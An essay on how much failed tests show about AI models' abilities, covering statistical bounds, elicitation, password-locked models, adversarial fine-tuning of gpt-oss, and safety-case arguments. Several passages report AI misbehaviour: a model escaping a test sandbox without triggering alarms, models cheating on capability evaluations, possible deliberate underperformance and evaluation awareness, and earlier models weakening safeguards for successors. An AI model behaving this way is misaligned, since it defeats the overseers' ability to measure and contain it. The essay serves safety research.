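In its August report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did not withdraw the claim about covert abilities, which outsiders have examined less closely than the one about automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

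## How much do failed tests show about what a model cannot do?

Like most inability claims, Anthropic's claim about covert action rests largely on tests that its models failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the testers allowed and how hard they tried to get the best performance from the models.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model has some unknown probability p of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. It will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies:

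(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves a simple rule:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once.

Ruling out success by a persistent user takes a great many tests. To keep the chance of even one success in 100 attempts below 10%, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.1% or lower, and showing that takes around 2,850 failures in a row. Testers therefore need nearly thirty attempts for every one they expect an attacker to make. That is practical for short questions but not for the AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower range, where a single attempt in April could use 100 million tokens. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview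 succeeded there in 30% of attempts. A model with that success rate would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have reported that the model was incapable of the task.

The 3/n rule is falsely reassuring when the attempts are too alike, because repeating a question measures only the chance variation in a model's answers to that question. Sixty straight failures on the four-sisters version of the Alice puzzle would have put GPT-4's success rate on that version below 5%, yet the model was almost always right on the four-brothers version.

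Test suites have the same problem. If 60 attempts consist of ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model always gets the same result on the same task, the tester has made only six observations. The upper bound is 39%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 50%, but it is accurate only for larger n.) Google DeepMind's reviewers made this kind of correction when they counted about three distinct tests among 11 challenges.

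An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. Suppose each of a model's break-in attempts has a 10% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success, because all attempts on a resistant target fail. But an attacker who can switch targets or learn from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

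In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They got this figure by extending a curve fitted to the model's scores. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries when privately searching public source code for flaws. On a live system, where each failure might alert the defenders, needing so many tries would probably deter an attacker. The number of attempts a tester should allow for therefore depends on how much a failure would set the attacker back.

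### What ordinary testing misses

No number of attempts can make up for poor elicitation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model that has already been trained, and expressed the benefit of each in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on a given test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

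| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
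| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one that a checking program rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The figure for tools comes from a model with 6.7 billion parameters that outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion and took about twenty times as much computing to train. Most of the improvements in the review raised performance more than using five times as much computing for training would have.

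Davidson and his co-authors estimated the gains entirely from other researchers' published results. They could often give only a lower bound, and they didn't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often limited to one kind of task. The sample probably overstates the typical gain, because researchers rarely write papers about improvements that didn't work. Companies now build some of these improvements into their models before release, so a test of a current model with its tools and reasoning turned on already includes them.

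A safety test can't include improvements that nobody has found yet, and those found after deployment can be large. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) notes that people discovered GPT-3's ability to reason step by step only several months after its wide release. Telling a model to think step by step could make it good at whole categories of problems that it otherwise failed. Bowman wrote that no known test or analysis could rule out such surprises.

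Enhancements are also cheap enough for many people to make. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost as much as GPT-4, that would be less than $500,000 and less than $5,000. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", so that protective measures start before a model reaches a level of ability considered dangerous.

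Even without new discoveries, small shortcomings in a test can together hide a lot of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices that testers make, such as whether to allow tools. If each choice lowers performance by 5%, the model keeps 63% of its performance overall, and if each lowers it by 10%, the model keeps 39%. Real choices interact, so the losses don't simply multiply. Readers usually can't check for such losses. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 21% of the papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to list, at a minimum, the elicitation methods used in each test.

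Refusals can lower a score too. When the AI Security Institute tested whether models would escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), it left refusals out of the success rate. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The model refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried to leave the most weakly protected sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. If the institute had counted refusals as failures, the figure would have been roughly 16%.

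### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

Testers normally can't tell how much their elicitation has missed, because they don't know everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. They could measure each model's performance with the password, so they knew how much each method had failed to recover.

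On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Fine-tuning worked less well for explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, where the models improved quickly but never reached the level they showed with the password.

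Demonstrations from a weaker model gave much poorer results. The locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and his co-authors noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried training with only a reward for correct answers and no demonstrations. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors, but it did worse in mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model that got hardly any mathematics problems right, so there were few correct answers to reward.

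These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to show that a model lacks an ability human experts have, because the experts can supply demonstrations. They are less encouraging for abilities beyond those of any human, where good demonstrations don't exist and chance successes may be rare.

The passwords may also have made the hidden abilities unusually easy to recover. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons could depend on the situation in much more complicated ways. Their experiments don't measure what a model could do with new tools or learn from further training.

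### OpenAI's search for the worst case

OpenAI used fine-tuning to support an inability claim when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone could retrain the model, so testing only the published version wasn't enough. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

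The extra training made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside organization.

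The extra training made little difference in hacking. After practicing on 264 challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. None of the several other approaches the team tried added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either field, even with robust fine-tuning. This is much better evidence of inability than an ordinary failed test, because the developer used its best training methods to try to get the model to that level.

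The biology argument has a weakness in its comparison with o3, which Wallace and his co-authors chose because OpenAI had rated it below "High". Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution, even though its test results were much like o3's. If OpenAI couldn't rule out "High" for the agent, a score near o3's is a weak reason to rule it out for gpt-oss. The hacking argument doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI considered both o3 and the agent well below "High" for hacking.

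The team also said it might have underestimated the model because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it had not restored the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it could already do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper about how much models can work out without readable reasoning, warns that heavy fine-tuning may teach a model new abilities. This hardly matters for a downloadable model, since an attacker can do as much harm with a dangerous skill they taught the model as with one it already had. It matters more for claims about what a model might do by itself inside a company, where nobody is going to give it that training.

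### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

Bowman argues that positive results on well-designed tests are much more reliable than negative ones. Suppose a model without the ability passes a test 2% of the time, by luck or marking error. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often a model with the ability would pass.

| Chance that an able model passes | A pass is likelier from an able model by a factor of | A failure is likelier from an unable model by a factor of |
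|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 80% | 40 | 5 |
| 95% | 48 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 98 |

In every row, a pass is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is strong evidence that it lacks the ability only if the test would very probably have detected it. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 99% only doubles the strength of the evidence from a pass, but it makes the evidence from a failure about fifty times as strong.

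Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities let testers estimate the chance of catching an ability instead of assuming that it is high. In the password experiments, that chance would have been high for programming after training on good demonstrations, and much lower for mathematics after training with rewards alone.

Passes can mislead too. Bowman cautions that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorized the answer or someone may have picked the best of many attempts. Models can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. If models with an ability passed a test 80% of the time and cheating let models without it pass 20% of the time, a pass would be only 4 times as likely from a model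 with the ability as from one without it, not 40 times.

False failures, where a model fails a test of something it can do, are the more dangerous error for a safety case. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models might underperform on purpose, in which case a failure would be weak evidence of inability. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Testers therefore can't assume that a model would behave the same way outside a test.

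A failure is most informative when the test is easier than the real activity and the testers can see what went wrong. OpenAI's hacking tests came fairly close to this. They included five simulated networks, four of them easy, which Wallace and colleagues expected any cybersecurity professional could break into. Real company networks are more complex. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals can't explain its scores, and the retrained version couldn't break into any of the networks without hints.

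The team found that most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These weaknesses make it more believable that it could not carry out a long attack by itself in August 2025. But better software around the model might reduce them, and the team acknowledged that more elaborate set-ups had helped models in other studies. o3 also scored zero on the networks without hints, so the test could not show how close either model was to succeeding.

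## How much weight should an inability argument get?

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and argues that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody should act on that figure as it stands, because the argument may contain an unnoticed mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to allow for such mistakes. They mainly considered particle accelerators, but their method applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely.

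### When the argument itself may be wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. The developer's 1 in 10,000 is only P(X | A). Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 10%:

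P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109

The total is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the developer's figure, and 92% of it comes from the second term. If further tests of the same kind lowered the developer's figure to 1 in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would reduce the total by 45%.

A developer who says that a model "cannot" cause the harm in effect sets the first term to zero. Ord and colleagues point out that there can still be a real risk, because the event is impossible only if the argument is right. In the example, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would remain.

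A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The 1 in 100 might be a 20% chance that the model has the ability after all, multiplied by a 5% chance that someone then uses it to cause the catastrophe. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a flawed argument for a conclusion that held up. It argued that the machine would not destroy the Earth, partly because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. The machine had run for five years before two researchers noticed that if such collisions did destroy planets, the only people left to consider the question would be on planets that had been lucky. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk came out even lower than before.

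Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics, had left an important reaction out of their model. An inability argument can go wrong in the same three places. Its theory may be mistaken about which abilities an AI system needs to do harm, its proxy tasks may leave out something that attackers use, or the testers may score the answers wrongly.

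Experience in aviation suggests that the theory deserves the most attention. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed a hazard, never from a failure to check that the systems met their requirements. The most damaging objections to Google DeepMind's scheming case were also about its theory, not its test results.

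The 10% and the 1 in 100 are invented, and Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone could find accurate values. But leaving out the second term sets it to zero, the one value that is certainly wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on either. When a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

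Doubt about an argument can move a middling estimate of risk in either direction, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of 1 in 10,000, because almost any other value is higher.

### Which record should set the chance of a flaw?

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. The raw retraction rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treated this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted, and they warned that mistakes are more common in some fields than in others.

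An inability argument belongs to several classes with very different track records. In the table, only the chance of a flaw varies, and the other two numbers are the same as in the example.

| Class of claim | Share that failed | Total risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, by adjusted retraction rate | 0.1% to 1% | 1.1 to 2 |
| Ceiling claims that failed mainly because of weak elicitation | 2 of 12 | 18 |
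| Ceiling claims refuted within their own scope | 6 of 12 | 51 |

The choice of reference class changes the answer by a factor of more than forty, so people who disagree about how much weight an inability argument should get may be comparing it with different things.

The case for using the ceiling claims is that they contain the same mistake an inability argument could make. Able people watched a machine fail, had a plausible explanation for the failure, and underestimated what the machine or its successors could do. A developer has an extra reason to make this mistake because it wants to release its product. Ord and colleagues warn that anyone who builds a risk model with a desired answer in mind is liable to reach that answer.

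The case against applying this record to safety cases is that claiming AI will never do something by a given method is far bolder than claiming a particular model can't do it this year. Eight of the ten failures under the loose rule came from new methods or greater scale. A new training method next year doesn't show that a developer was wrong about the model it released this year.

This second argument seems right, and it rules out using the 50% figure directly. But it doesn't bring the chance of a flaw down to the rate at which papers are retracted. The two failures from weak elicitation are the kind that would also defeat an argument about a single model. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they make 10% seem like a reasonable starting point.

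The record of developers' own claims should be the best guide to how much weight an inability argument deserves, but it is hard to interpret because companies mostly added safeguards without establishing whether the model had the ability. Developers also don't give a figure for that weight. DeepMind listed ways its scheming inability case could fail and expected the case to hold anyway, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no estimate of how likely those failures were and no explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable.

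Another approach is to estimate the chance of a flaw from the parts of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using seven connected parts of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. To be 95% confident in all seven parts together, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Even 90% confidence, which matches the 10% chance of a flaw in the example, requires 98.5% in each.

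Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for parts that depend on future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Their calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A case that supports the same claim in several separate ways could justify more confidence. It is also easier to be confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below some stated percentage than that a model poses no risk at all.

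### How confidence falls during a deployment

An argument that is sound on the day of release may not stay sound, because people go on finding better prompts and building better tools. If it has a 3% chance of failing each month, the chance that it survives t months is:

P(still sound) = 0.97^t

After a year, this is about 69%. The developer was probably less than certain at the start, so the table also shows what happens if confidence starts at 90%. The last column shows the result of putting that confidence into the flawed-argument formula.

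| Months since release | Still sound, if certain at release | Still sound, if 90% sure at release | Total risk in the second case, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 89% | 80% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 69% | 62% | 3.8 |
| 24 | 48% | 43% | 5.7 |
| 36 | 33% | 30% | 7.0 |

The risk more than triples in a year even though the model has not changed, which is why such an argument should have an expiry condition.

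The 3% monthly failure rate is an assumption that the ceiling claims can only roughly check. The four testable claims from before 2005 stood for a total of 128 years before they failed, which is a rate of about 3% a *year*. The eight made since 2020 have stood for a total of about eleven years, with six failures under the loose rule, which is about 4% to 5% a month. Both figures include successes by new systems, so they overstate how quickly an argument about one model would fail, and the recent figure comes from claims that are famous for failing fast. A developer could reasonably defend a rate well below 3% a month, particularly for a model that it has already fine-tuned as hard as it can. For a model that anyone can download, even 1% a month leaves only a 70% chance that the argument still holds after three years.

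The rate at which inability arguments fail may also vary, since one discovery, such as step-by-step prompting, can defeat many of them at once. A developer may also be unsure what the rate is. If 1% and 5% a month are equally likely, the chance that an argument still holds is 71% after one year and 43% after three. At a known rate of 3% a month, the three-year chance would be only 33%. The difference arises because an argument that has already lasted a long time is more likely to be one of the durable ones.

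This raises the question of how much a quiet year should restore confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a rule of thumb: after n hours without a failure, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. Laplace's rule, which gave the estimates for ceiling claims, leads to nearly the same result. If every monthly failure rate was equally likely beforehand, then after n months without failure:

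P(no failure in the next m months) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With no other evidence, twelve quiet months give a 52% chance (13/25) that the next twelve will be quiet too. To be 90% confident of a quiet year ahead, a developer would need 107 quiet months, or nearly nine years, which is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. In practice developers have other evidence, but a good record in use adds little to it. A quiet year may also mean only that no skilled attacker tried, or that one tried and nobody noticed.

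Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes assurance in established safety engineering as a process that starts with development and ends when the owner retires the system. He adds that engineers usually consider a specified environment and the intended use, not adversarial use. An inability argument about misuse isn't restricted to either, which is one reason to expect confidence in it to fall faster than confidence in an argument about a bridge or a boiler.

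### What should people use these arguments for?

Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because it is the "simplest and best understood argument" that a system will not do something. A developer who uses it doesn't have to prove anything about the model's aims or safeguards. The team acknowledged that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false, which would invalidate the conclusion. They valued the exercise partly because it makes a developer's reasoning explicit, so critics can see exactly where they disagree, as the review of DeepMind's case shows. But the best understood argument can still be weak, and its simplicity is no reason to estimate a lower chance of a flaw than the evidence supports.

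Bloomfield and Rushby are much more skeptical. Engineers gain confidence in a critical system by understanding how it works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Testers have to treat it as a black box, using methods such as random tests and attempts to provoke bad behavior, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They compare two arguments about whether a nuclear power station could explode like a bomb. The first is that it can't, because the reactor core doesn't contain enough of the right material. The second is that the core does contain enough, but that an explosion is very unlikely according to calculations. The first argument is much stronger, and most inability arguments resemble the second. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the results of such tests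 depend on which ones the testers think of.

A developer can reply that it has more than black-box access. It has the model's parameters and can fine-tune the model toward the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That is an improvement, but the developer is still inferring inability from failures, without a reason in the model's design why it couldn't do the task.

Not every decision needs as much confidence as one about a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby want the rigor of an assessment to depend on how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and on whether people could recover from it. By that standard, the same test results might justify offering a model through a company's own servers for three months but not publishing its parameters.

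OpenAI takes a position between these two. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably at each level. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, which have more to do with control than with inability.

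It is sensible to start writing safety cases before anyone can write a perfect one. Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that decision-makers needn't wait for experts to agree on what makes a case adequate. But aiming for better safety cases doesn't settle what to do when the current one falls short. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety cases, because companies' claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove. She also finds it hard to put a confident bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even for a period of months. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

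Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to requiring a company to halt development whenever auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model "capable enough to be dangerous is safe", so the decisions will rest on "unprincipled judgements". Because there is so much pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve dangerous models, so companies would have the auditors' approval without being any safer. He also thinks that judging deployments one by one would be inadequate even if the judgements were perfect. Someone could still steal the model or the method for making it, and a company that waits until danger is close may take longer to stop than it expected.

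The main objection still applies to an inability argument, even though the argument concerns models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, because someone has to decide whether a given model is in that group. METR's estimate of Anthropic's research acceleration, for example, spanned the threshold, so a determined company could read it as below the threshold and a determined critic could read it as above.

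Westover's alternatives include a rule that companies can't use a model for AI research until six months after making it. An auditor can verify a date far more easily than an ability. Six months is no more principled than an auditor's judgement, but a legislature has to choose it only once, and a company can't reopen the question with each new model. Westover argues persuasively that inability arguments shouldn't be the only check on companies. That doesn't make them useless as one input, and he says that risk assessment matters in deciding the right pace.

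### The cost of assuming an ability that isn't there

A developer should not always assume the worst, because filters on biology and hacking also hinder vaccine researchers and network defenders, and delaying a release delays its benefits. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their template because they assume somebody else has already weighed them in setting the acceptable level of risk. For most AI systems, nobody has done that weighing, at least not openly.

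The numbers in the flawed-argument example can show how the balance works. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a set of safeguards would cut the risk by 90%.

- At the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards save an expected $90,000.
- At the corrected figure of 1.09 in 1,000, they save about $980,000.

Safeguards that cost $500,000, including the value of the legitimate work they block, are worthwhile only after the correction, and safeguards that cost $5 million are not worthwhile with or without it. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the $5 million safeguards are worthwhile either way, so the dispute about the chance of a flaw no longer affects the decision.

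People who worry most about AI expect losses at the upper end of that scale or far beyond it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI minuscule compared with those of underregulating it. Westover wants stricter limits than most but still lists pausing too long as a downside, because an adversary might build powerful AI first. Both are writing about the whole industry, where one country's restraint may help another. For a single model, the downsides of caution are more ordinary and easier to estimate.

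Overestimating a model's danger is easier to reverse than underestimating it. A company that wrongly assumes its model is dangerous can remove the safeguards once better tests show they aren't needed. If it wrongly assumes the model is harmless and publishes the parameters, it can't get them back.

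## What evidence would make an inability argument last?

Evidence can make an inability claim more likely to stay true for its stated period, or make it more likely that somebody will notice in time if the claim becomes false. A developer needs both kinds, especially before a release that it can't reverse.

### A named version, tools and period

The easiest improvement is to narrow the claim. "The March version of this model, with a web browser and a code interpreter, cannot do X before September" can prove false in fewer ways than "this model cannot do X".

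Only 7 of the 40 studies that Iacono examined identified the tested model precisely. Even an exact product name can mislead, because, as Iacono notes, Anthropic could route requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who sent hacking questions to Fable 5 might have been testing Opus 4.8 without knowing it. Iacono asks researchers to record how they reached the model, what tools it had and its reasoning setting, and to recheck claims that AI "cannot" do something after a major new release or a material change in the surrounding software.

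The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how specific a scope can be. Their imaginary model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and one limit in its safety case is about 10²⁵ operations of further training, a little over 10% of the original amount. A developer can count the operations on its own servers, but it can only estimate the other limit, a year's worth of gains from better prompts and scaffolding.

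A narrow inability claim is no use if people can run the model outside the conditions it covers. If the claim covers a model with two tools and users can connect a third, the developer has to either block the third tool or test the model with it.

### Turning a safety margin into months

A safety margin allows for mistakes in the tests and for later gains in ability. One way to measure the margin is with the time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

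Suppose that danger begins at tasks that take a person eight times as long as those the model can do. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so the margin is three doublings. Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time, in November 2026, at about 3.6 months:

3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months

The testers probably missed some of the model's ability, so a careful developer would subtract one doubling for weak elicitation:

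(3 − 1) × 3.6 = 7.2 months

The answer depends on which period supplies the doubling time. The other three rates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January.

| Trend | Doubling time | Three doublings | After subtracting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19 months | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months | 8.6 months |
| Latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 7.2 months |
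| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

These rates describe how fast the best new models improve, so they suit a claim that also covers a developer's next few models, as Google DeepMind's scheming case did. If a released model isn't retrained, its margin should shrink more slowly, as people find better prompts and tools. But the calculation assumes that progress won't speed up. Cotra warns that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

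Subtracting one doubling is a guess. When METR ran the same tasks in two software set-ups, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 in the other, a gap of about 0.6 doublings. The gaps for four other models were smaller. One doubling would cover these differences, but it might not cover how much an attacker could improve the model by fine-tuning it.

The measured horizon may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take people hardly changed the doubling time, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. Subtracting those 1.2 doublings as well leaves 0.8 doublings, or 2.9 months.

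The choice of tasks can matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings in each case. A developer who measured its model on messy office work but set the danger level using tidy benchmark tasks could therefore report a five-doubling margin that came entirely from the difference in tasks. The measured horizon and the danger level need to be based on the same kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the method suits cyberattacks much better than biological weapons.

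Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A margin from 3 minutes to 24 would therefore provide almost no protection, even though it spans three doublings.

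An attacker who can retry doesn't need a 50% success rate. If an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as in Ord's half-life model, its success rate on tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. With 100 independent attempts, it has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying helps only with the rest.

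A margin that is clear for one model may be impossible to confirm for the next. METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, so a danger level three doublings higher would have been about 43 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon for it of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. The central estimate was just over one doubling above the Opus 4.5 figure, but the top of the range was already past the danger level, so the developer could not have shown from this measurement that any margin remained.

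The range was so wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and its November update added much longer ones. To show a reliable margin below the danger level, the hardest tests need to reach that level.

### A skill the model can't do without

An inability argument is more convincing if it explains why the model fails. If an attack requires a certain skill, and separate tests show that the model lacks it, the developer has a reason to expect the model to fail at versions of the attack that nobody tried.

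METR may have found such a skill in AI research in its November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is some reason to expect this weakness to last, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

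The separate test should use a different method from the main one, and preferably different testers, so that one fault can't produce both failures.

The bigger danger is that the skill isn't necessary. Poor research judgement evidently didn't stop AI from speeding up progress at Anthropic, since the staff could supply the judgement. The lack of that skill is evidence that models can't run a research program alone, but not that they can't greatly accelerate one. Misuse raises the same problem, because an attacker may have the skill the model lacks.

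### Limits outside the model

Someone with perfect instructions for making a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, and a model that could shut down a power station still needs access to the station's network. Limits like these can hold even if the model is far more capable than tests showed.

An argument that relies on limits outside the model is no longer purely about inability, because somebody has to maintain those limits. The developer may control access to its own network, but not who sells laboratory equipment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that the steps toward harm that don't involve AI may become easier, so developers have to keep revisiting the case. For example, a new mail-order laboratory service could invalidate the argument even if the model hasn't changed.

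A model can also weaken the safeguards meant to contain its successors. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes "precursor pathways", in which a later model exploits the gap an earlier one left. This can happen without bad intentions if staff come to rely on the earlier model too much and check less. The company should therefore inspect its safeguards again before it deploys each new model.

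### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

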